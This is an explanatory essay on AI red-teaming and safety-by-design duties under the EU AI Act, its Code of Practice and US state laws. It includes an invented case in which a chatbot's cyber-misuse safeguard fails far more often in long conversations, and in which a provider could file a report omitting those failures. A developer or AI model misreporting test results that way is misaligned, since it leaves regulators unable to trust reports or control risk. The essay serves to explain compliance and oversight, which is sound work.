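# Safety-by-design and red-teaming duties in AI regulation: what counts as documented risk mitigation

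## What safety-by-design and red-teaming duties are

Safety-by-design and red-teaming duties are legal obligations on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Safety by design means building a product in a way that removes or reduces risks, before relying on warnings, careful users or later clean-up. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix the flaws they find. The law often also requires developers to document this work. For example, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document "adversarial testing", the Act's term for testing under deliberate attack. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name.

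A developer can document that it considered a risk and tested for it without having made anything safer. Most practical questions in this field therefore concern what a record must contain before an outsider should believe that the developer dealt with the risk.

### Design, guard, warn

Safety by design comes from product safety, where engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. A manufacturer should design the hazard out if it can, put a guard between the hazard and the user if it cannot, and rely on a warning only as a last resort. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) illustrates this ranking with examples. A hair spray maker can replace a flammable propellant with a nonflammable one. A punch press can require the operator to press two switches at once, one with each hand, which keeps fingers out from under the piston. Warnings come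 last because people may not see, understand or follow them.

Their most telling example is a turkey fryer, a large pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand that tips over if a child or a dog bumps into it. The manual advised buyers to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg or a ring around the base would have protected them better at little extra cost.

The EU wrote the ranking into its Machinery Regulation, which requires manufacturers to eliminate or minimise hazards, then protect people from the risks that remain, then inform users of any risks the protection doesn't cover, "in the order given". Manufacturers must also plan for predictable misuse and, where the risks call for it, design control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". These duties are close to what AI laws expect of developers. Article 9 of the AI Act applies much the same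 ranking to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring.

American courts reached a similar position. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), a Massachusetts court held that where a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, the designer "may not avoid liability by simply warning of the possible injury". *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, an article in the trade magazine In Compliance, quotes the ruling but points out that neither the courts nor the engineering literature specify when a safer design would cost so much, or impair the product so much, that a manufacturer may use a guard or a warning instead. Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the ranking, conceded in 1985 that it "was born out of consensus, not research".

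Car seats show the difficulty. A passenger who reclines the seat in a moving car loses the shoulder belt's protection. Carmakers could apparently build seats that do not recline that far, but nearly all of them only put a warning in the manual. Laughery and Wogalter report two reasons: the makers believe customers want the feature, and a tired driver can pull over and use it to rest. A manufacturer has to be able to produce such reasons later, whether or not they are good enough. In Compliance advises manufacturers to document why they moved down the ranking, so that a jury does not conclude that they took the easy way out. This kind of record is a forerunner of the documentation in AI law.

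Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, applied the phrase "safety by design" to online services in *Safety by Design Principles* (2019), part of an initiative it began developing in 2018. One of its principles is that the burden of safety "should never fall solely upon the user". In *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, Howell (2026) describes the approach as eliminating harms before they occur instead of retrofitting safeguards afterwards. As her title suggests, this may not be feasible when harms are uncertain. The hazards of a general-purpose model are harder to foresee than the risk that a three-legged fryer will tip over, because the developer cannot list in advance everything that millions of people will try to do with the model. The developer therefore has to search for hazards.

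### From war games to language models

Red-teaming, the practice of looking for weaknesses by playing the enemy, is about two centuries old. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept the colours in simulations it ran for the US government, using red for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units to challenge widely shared assumptions.

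The US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to probe the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Red-teaming lost some of its earlier features when it was adapted to AI. Majumdar and colleagues argue that it began as criticism of a plan while people could still change it, whereas AI companies mostly attack models they have already built. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security. The AI papers did not report any "pre-engagement" stage, the preparatory work in which a security team would normally settle the rules of the exercise. Without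 a written record of what the testers were supposed to cover, nobody can later judge whether they covered it.

AI flaws can also be harder to diagnose and fix than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often repair a security hole with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues, and developers often cannot tell why a particular failure occurred. A red team's finding may therefore lead to only a partial repair, and somebody then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the measures against it are in place.

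### What the official definitions leave open

The US executive order of October 2023 made red-teaming a term of federal policy. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". While the order was in force, developers of the most powerful systems had to report their red-team results to the Department of Commerce, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. His own order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majumdar and colleagues' 2025 working definition of red-teaming still follows the 2023 wording almost phrase for phrase.

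The Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 guidance document from NIST, the US standards institute, calls red-teaming "an evolving practice" and describes several kinds of team. The glossary in another NIST publication, AI 700-2, defines the term much more narrowly. The EU AI Act does not define adversarial testing. It comes closest with a passing "e.g. red teaming" in *Annex XI*, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market.

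| Text | Who tests | What they look for | How hard they must try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, in the Federal Register | "Most often" a dedicated red team | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, misuse | No level set |
| Generative AI Profile, from NIST | The public, experts, a mix of both, or people working with AI | Adverse behaviour, how it could arise, weak safeguards | No amount set; results depend on the testers' expertise |
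| AI 700-2, from NIST | Human testers | Whether an application keeps to its guardrails | No level set |
| EU AI Act and its recital | Internal or independent external testers | Systemic risks | "State of the art", without further detail |

These differences affect what testing counts. If a company has one AI model attack another while a few people supervise, that is red-teaming under the first NIST document but perhaps not under the second. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* noted that the 2023 order's definition did not necessarily require adversarial methods, which security professionals would regard as the defining feature of red-teaming. The EU's phrase "state of the art" is more demanding because the standard changes as the field advances, so a test that was good enough two years ago may not be now. But providers can't know in advance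 how much testing will satisfy an official.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) organises its survey of the field around questions that a usable definition would have to settle: what counts as success, which model the team tested and at what stage of development, and which threat the team had in mind. None of the official texts answers all of these questions, so the answers have to come from the developer's own record.

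### Why legislators prescribe a process

Legislators could instead have set a required result, such as a maximum number of harmful answers per thousand attempts. Product law uses numerical measures where possible. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to state how loud a machine is at the workstation, along with the uncertainty of the measurement, once the noise exceeds 70 dB(A). There is no comparable unit for how readily a model helps with a cyberattack. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that such a measure is hard to find because a generative model's output shifts with small changes in the wording of a request, and the same model may be used in products in unrelated industries. Governments can instead name the outcomes that worry them most and require testers to look for them. Eichen wrote while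 the 2023 order was still in force, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

A fixed number would also become outdated quickly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) observes that traditional rulemaking often moves more slowly than the technology. It notes that the cost of querying a system at a given level of performance fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. The AI Act deals with this by referring to codes and standards that others can update. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available.

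Developers also know more about their models than regulators do. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to describe its model's architecture, where the training data came from, and the main design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made". Hardly anyone outside the company could write that document. In the United States, the government can examine a new model early only if the developer consents, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. A regulator with so little independent information can hardly specify the right safeguard itself, but it can require the developer to choose one, test it and explain the choice.

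Critics have long objected that rules of this kind reward paperwork. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the company tracks the problems testers find, fixes them and checks the fixes. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that bringing some systems into line with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, which gives firms a reason to comply with the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. They point to seed producers who, once the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, turned to radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that fell outside the legal definition.

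This is suggestive rather than conclusive. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of such conduct under the AI Act, and their examples mostly concern firms avoiding a rule's coverage rather than testing badly under it. Still, the basic worry seems right to the extent that an official sees only documents. Prabhakar and colleagues, who score governments' written AI policies for a comparison that is kept up to date, do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance or of benefit to anyone.

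### The chain from risk to decision

The following case, including all its figures, is invented to illustrate the problem. A provider is about to release a large general-purpose model in the EU and the United States, through a chat product and an interface on which other companies can build. The model is very good at writing and reviewing software, which accounts for much of its commercial value, but the same skill could help someone break into computer systems. The provider cannot remove the skill without ruining the product, so it relies on a safeguard against cyber misuse that combines training the model to refuse requests for help with attacks and a separate filter that checks inputs and outputs.

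The provider's red team first tries single requests, and the safeguard fails in 4 of 200 attempts, an attack success rate of 2 percent. The team then tries long conversations. The safeguard fails in 28 of 200, or 14 percent, and at first nobody at the company knows why.

The provider could now file a report stating that it carried out red-teaming and measured an attack success rate of 2 percent. Every word would be true. What makes the report worthless is that a reader cannot get from the 2 percent back to the risk, or forward to a decision that took the long conversations into account. A regulator will expect to be able to follow the whole path:

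| Link | What the provider's record should show in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone uses the model to attack computer systems, and how much harm that could do |
| Design choice | Why the provider kept the programming skill and chose refusal training plus a filter |
| Test | Who attacked which version of the model, in single requests and in long conversations |
| Finding | 2 percent in single requests, 14 percent in long conversations |
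| Fix | What the provider changed in the safeguard, and why it expected the change to help |
| Retest | How the changed safeguard held up in long conversations, and whether the change broke anything else |
| Decision | Who approved or delayed the release, and what residual risk they accepted |

No single law sets out these seven links in this form. They combine the duties in Article 55 to test for and mitigate systemic risks, the design rationale and test descriptions that Annex XI requires, and the steps that Majumdar and colleagues recommend for turning findings into repairs. An official who doubts the release decision can work backwards through the retest, the fix and the finding to see where the reasoning fails. In the 2 percent report, it fails at the finding, because the report omits the 28 failures and so leaves the provider nothing to fix or retest.

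## Finding out which duty applies and how strict it is

Where the provider in the invented case sells the model determines whether it could lawfully file the 2 percent report. The EU requires it to test for systemic risks and mitigate them. California requires it to publish and follow a Framework, the standing document on how a developer assesses risks and which risks it accepts. Texas doesn't require testing, but gives a company a defence in court if it discovers a violation through its own red-teaming. A large developer will usually fall under all three kinds of law.

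### Duties to test and mitigate

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. One company can owe duties for both.

A model's duties depend mostly on how much computation went into training it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video will normally count as general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model also poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, so the two-week period can start during training.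 The provider may argue in the notification that its model poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

Companies that fine-tune someone else's model rarely inherit these duties. In the Commission's reading, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Keeping a model in-house is a less reliable way to avoid the duties, since the Commission treats internal use as placing the model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others. These readings come from guidelines that do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

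Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document its testing, unless it releases the model under a free and open licence and the model poses no systemic risk. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires technical documentation that covers the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", but it does not require the provider to attack the model. On that wording, a provider that did little testing could comply by documenting that testing accurately.

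Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk. A separate clause requires their providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", so a provider that red-teamed its model thoroughly but released it unchanged would still break the law. Neither clause specifies how much providers must reduce the risk.

Under *Article 101*, also in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. The same limit applies to a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses the Commission access to the model. To impose any of these fines, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Records of what a company tested and why it accepted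 the result make negligence harder to prove, but a written finding that nobody acted on is strong evidence against the company.

The wording is tighter for high-risk systems. Article 9 states that they "shall be tested", in any event before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this, but in practice the provider decides first, since it runs the risk management system. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Article 15 also regulates the result, requiring high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting their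 weaknesses.

None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. For systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model can go on sale without new paperwork. This gives providers an odd incentive to launch early and then leave the design alone. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

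The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, from the law firm Cooley, advises clients not to "stand down on compliance planning."

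The amendment made the law stricter in one area. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it reliably. The preamble counts measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A weak safeguard can therefore make the whole product illegal, and providers have reason to keep test results at hand because the measures must work "demonstrably". Testing for child sexual abuse material raises a further legal problem because producing it is a crime. The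 preamble lists red-teaming to check compliance as a legitimate use, but a tester would still need a defence under national law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, resembles Article 55 in form. Developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life cycle if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets further criteria in the implementing decree. The sanction is far weaker, with fines capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any.

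### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Article 55 is short and states its duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, the EU's official but voluntary 2025 code for general-purpose AI, turns these duties into specific measures in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the code does not change a provider's legal duties, but it does change how the provider proves that it has met them.

The Code is a stopgap until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard that the Commission has requested. A company that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means officials must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The preamble to the European Union's amendment says that codes of practice do not grant this presumption and have "limited legal effect". In principle, a provider could therefore follow the whole Code and still breach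 Article 55, though the Commission would have some trouble arguing this because it has itself assessed the Code as adequate.

The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, but this looks like a leftover, since according to the preamble providers can rely on a code that has passed the assessment.

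Signing the Code brought a more tangible benefit in the first year. Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That leaves Article 101, which requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A commitment to run a particular test might therefore increase the fine for a company that skipped it.

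A provider that has not signed the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the European Commission expects it to explain why those means are adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A non-signatory can run the same tests as a signatory and be just as compliant, but it must also defend its choice of tests, which will probably be judged against the Code.

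### Duties to publish a Framework and follow it

American states have mostly taken a different approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on regulating the most capable models by having developers implement and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first such law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and it reserves the main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a Framework for catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics the Framework must cover, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and uses outside assessors. It does not require red-teaming or set a level of safety that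 the model must reach. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to comply with its own Framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments industry publication. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

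The European and Californian duties have different weaknesses. To show a breach of Article 55, an official has to argue that a provider's mitigation was inadequate by a standard set outside the company. Experts may disagree about what the state of the art was on the day of release, and a provider can lose even if it did everything it promised. To show a breach of a Californian Framework, the official compares what the company wrote with what it did. That is much easier to prove, but the company sets the standard itself. A developer that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly breach its Framework, while one that promises 500 attempts in long conversations can breach it by running only 499.

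SB 53 limits this weakness in two ways. A developer that materially changes its Framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot weaken its commitments without disclosing the change. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the Framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Neither rule prevents a developer from publishing a vague Framework. The law relies on journalists, customers and competitors to notice vagueness, and it is too early to know whether they will.

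The EU's Code of Practice combines the two approaches. Signatories also have to write a Framework and follow it, but here the AI Office can object that the Framework itself is too weak.

### Testing as a legal defence

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) has applied since January 1, 2026 to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, whatever the size of the model or the company. It bans a short list of practices, including developing a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation the company cannot cure, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

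Testing can provide a defence. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". It can also rely on feedback from others, on following state agencies' guidelines, or on an internal review if it substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework such as NIST's Generative AI Profile. The statute does not define how thorough the testing must be. Read literally, the defence doesn't require the company to fix the violation it found, although a separate provision gives it a reason to. The attorney general must give the company 60 days to cure the violation before suing. To use this opportunity, the company must supply documents showing how it cured the violation and must have changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

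Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination by high-risk systems, contained a more demanding version of this defence when it was signed in 2024. A company had to discover a violation through adversarial testing, red-teaming, user feedback or internal review, cure it, and comply with NIST's risk management framework or an equivalent. The legislature later postponed the act to June 30, 2026, and the law has remained in dispute, so a company should confirm that the defence is in the statute currently in force before building a testing programme around it.

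Such defences can encourage companies to test their systems by partly easing the fear that the results will be used against them. But the value of a defence depends on what the law prohibits. The Texas bans mostly require intent, so a developer that merely built a poor safeguard has little to defend itself against and gains little legal protection from testing.

### The thresholds, dates and penalties compared

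The table leaves out Illinois, whose law follows the California pattern, and Colorado.

| Law | Who it covers | Applies from | Wording on testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
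| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027 for listed areas; August 2, 2028 for regulated products | "shall be tested" | €15 million or 3% of turnover; the lower of the two for smaller firms |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | January 22, 2026, with a grace period for fines | Identify, assess and mitigate risks; no separate duty to red-team | 30 million won |
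| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 | Publish how the developer assesses risks; no duty to red-team | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Texas, TRAIGA | Anyone developing or deploying AI in the state | January 1, 2026 | "adversarial testing or red-team testing", as a defence | $200,000 per incurable violation; $40,000 a day if it continues |

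Because the EU threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26, some models are subject to testing duties in the EU but not to the Framework duty in California. The penalties differ even more. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the EU's 3 percent penalty is €300 million, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million.

### Bills before the US Congress

Congress could still change the American rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as of December 4, 2026, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and like FRONTIER it leaves testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a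 discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal and external use, models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year preemption clause aimed at state laws on AI model development, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Any of the three new bills would probably add a duty to test and mitigate to the states' duties to publish. For now, developers have to plan around state law.

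### The long-conversation failure under three laws

Suppose the provider in the invented case trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has annual revenue of $2 billion. These figures put the company above every threshold in the table. Its safeguard still fails in 14 percent of long conversations.

In the EU, the model's compute brings it under Article 55. The provider must document the long conversations because they were part of its adversarial testing, and it must mitigate the risk they revealed. A report with only the 2 percent figure would meet neither duty, and the provider could also be fined for misleading information if it sent that report to the Commission in response to a request for information. Signing the Code would give the provider a list of measures to follow. Without the Code, it would have to explain why its own approach is adequate given the 14 percent figure. Under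 the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also supervises the chat product because the same company built the product and the model.

A customer that builds a hiring tool on the model's interface becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Once the high-risk duties begin, the customer must have a written agreement with the model's provider on the information and technical access it needs to comply. It would have an obvious reason to ask about a known weakness in long conversations.

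In California, the outcome depends on what the company has published. Suppose the company promises in its Framework to test the cyber safeguard in long conversations and to hold back any release if more than 5 percent of attempts succeed. Releasing at 14 percent would break that promise, and the attorney general could prove it with little more than the Framework and the test log. If the company had promised only "rigorous testing", the same release would probably be lawful. The company could also raise its limit to 15 percent before the release, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

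SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it includes cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. When someone coaxes help with an attack out of a chatbot over a long conversation, a human is directing the attack, so the provider could argue that this misuse falls entirely outside the statute, even if its Framework covers it. No court has settled whether a developer can violate SB 53 by breaking a voluntary commitment.

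In Texas, the provider has most likely not broken the law. It trained the model to refuse help with attacks, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to encourage crime, and the statute separately protects a developer when another person misuses its system. If the attorney general disagreed, the provider could point out that the red team found the failure. To show this, it would need the log of the long conversations, whose results the 2 percent report leaves out.

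## Identifying risks and reducing them through design

The red team in the invented case found the weakness only because someone thought to test long conversations. Testers mostly look for risks that are already on a list, so a developer has to write the list first and decide which risks it can remove through design. Article 9 of the EU AI Act gives the most detailed instructions for this step. It covers high-risk systems and does not apply yet, but the Code of Practice already calls for similar work on general-purpose models.

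### Article 9, step by step

Suppose a customer of the invented provider builds a tool that ranks job applicants. *Article 9* requires the customer to identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. For example, it might rank people lower for gaps in their employment, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The customer must then estimate how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. A recruiter who is short of time, for instance, may reject everyone outside the top group without reading their applications, even if the manual advises against it. After release, the customer must add any risks that show up in its monitoring data. This process continues for the tool's whole life, so a risk list that is never updated after launch does not comply.

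The text is oddly drafted, but it makes more sense to read it as requiring providers to design out the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them, since evaluation alone would achieve little. The clause that requires countermeasures refers only to the risks of intended use, so on its own it would let the customer study misuse by the hurried recruiter without acting on it. But a later paragraph requires providers to design out risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole procedure, which includes misuse.

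The first countermeasure is design. The customer could withhold employment dates from the model and hide an applicant's rank until the recruiter has opened the file. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it needs controls, such as a second person who reviews a sample of the rejections. It must also inform the employers that use the tool and, where appropriate, train them, taking into account what they are likely to know already. The customer must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use it to pick apprentices.

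Measures can interfere with each other. Deleting data on applicants' sex protects their privacy but makes it harder to check whether the tool discriminates against women. Article 9 requires providers to consider such interactions and strike "an appropriate balance", but it doesn't explain how.

### What "technically feasible" excuses

Providers must design out risks only "in as far as technically feasible". Taken literally, this limit excuses almost nothing, because a developer can nearly always make an AI system safer by making it less useful. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The legislators replaced that wording but did not define the new phrase, and lawyers disagree about whether it lets a company weigh costs against benefits.

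Industry objects that, under a strict reading, a company would have to spend a million euros to prevent a thousand euros' worth of harm. Some useful products would then never reach the market, although the Act lists support for innovation among its aims. A more technical objection is that nobody can reliably say which training data are harmful. A draft of the Code included a duty for providers to describe how they deal with such data. One industry submission asked the drafters to limit this duty to cases where this is technically feasible and it is legally clear which material is unsuitable, such as child sexual abuse material.

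The counterargument is that the Act uses the word "technically", and that lawmakers can say so explicitly when they want cost to count. eSafety's *Online Safety Designated Internet Services Class 1A Class 1B Industry Standard 2024* (2024), which is binding on websites and apps in Australia, excuses a provider from using a detection system if this is "not technically feasible or reasonably practicable". In Australian law, the second phrase usually brings in cost. Even then, the provider must take "appropriate alternative action". The EU's medical device rules expressly require weighing a device's risks against its benefits, and Article 9 has no such clause.

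The reply seems right about cost but too strict about usefulness. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, so a provider could argue that a measure would defeat the purpose of the product. The argument that a workable fix was expensive is much weaker. A provider that rejects a design option should therefore be able to show how the option would have affected the product, preferably with a measurement, and should use cost mainly to choose between measures that work about equally well.

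The loss of a useful ability does not always fully justify rejecting a safety measure either. In a recital of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of that part of the Code of Practice, signatories recognise that they should develop targeted methods that reduce a danger while keeping the benefits, for example by limiting help with biological weapons without unduly weakening biomedical research. According to the recital, such precision takes more effort. A provider that tested only the crudest version of a measure, such as removing everything about computer security from the training data, has not shown that a narrower version would fail.

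### Showing that somebody considered the alternative

Evidence that a developer considered alternative designs is stronger if it dates from before the release, since anyone can claim to have done so after an accident. Stronger evidence also describes the rejected option in enough detail for an engineer to recognise it, and includes the results of any trial, the name of the person who made the decision, and what would make that person reconsider.

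Australia's standard comes close to requiring this. A service that has to assess its own risks must write down its plan and method, follow them, and keep a record that includes the reasons for the result. Before making a material change, many services, including the riskier generative AI ones, must also assess which features and settings could minimise the risk, choose "the most appropriate and effective", and build those in. A provider that does this properly will have a list of options made before the change.

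The Code is looser. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, but they may leave the material scattered and compile it only when the AI Office asks for it. This saves paperwork, but signatories may end up assembling the reasons for a decision after it has gone wrong, when it is tempting to recall better reasons than the ones they had.

### Four fixed risks and an open search

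Every signatory of the Code has to examine four risks, however harmless it believes its model to be:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them possible for people who previously lacked the skill.
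- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The signatory must then compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as past incidents, near misses and information about similar models. The Code's examples include damage to critical infrastructure and harm to public mental health.

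The signatory next narrows the list to systemic risks, which must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. These criteria can exclude serious harms. If an older, weaker model gives equally bad advice to people in a mental health crisis, a provider could argue that the risk is not specific to its new model. Providers cannot make that argument about the four fixed risks, which cover the dangers that worried the drafters most.

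For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios that describe how the harm might come about. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. Later risk modelling builds on these scenarios, and vague ones give testers little to try. For example, a tester given only "misuse for cyberattacks" might send 200 single requests and try nothing else.

The signatories are still working out what a good scenario looks like. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that the signatories' taskforce discussed how to define realistic cases of manipulation through chatbots, applications or widely distributed AI-generated content. At the next meeting, on July 17, 2026, the AI Office presented data on the use of released models as another source of ideas. CADE's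 *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes how this data can supplement the tests that providers run before release. In the invented case, usage data from an earlier model might have shown that many programmers keep one conversation going all day, which would have been a good reason to test long conversations early.

Providers can easily leave some users out of their scenarios. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds that biological risk evaluations have largely focused on ordinary public release. They have given less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which typically give vetted users abilities that the public does not get. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as a mitigation. This is sensible,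 but it also creates a group who may face weaker safeguards and who need their own scenario. GovAI adds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document these risks, which makes it hard to compare companies' work.

The Code does not rank its mitigations the way Article 9 does. Its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and widening access to the model in stages as experience accumulates. Filtering the training data comes closest to designing the hazard out, while an output filter leaves the hazard in place and protects people from it. A signatory may use an output filter without first trying to design the hazard out, as long as the filter is robust enough when people attack it.

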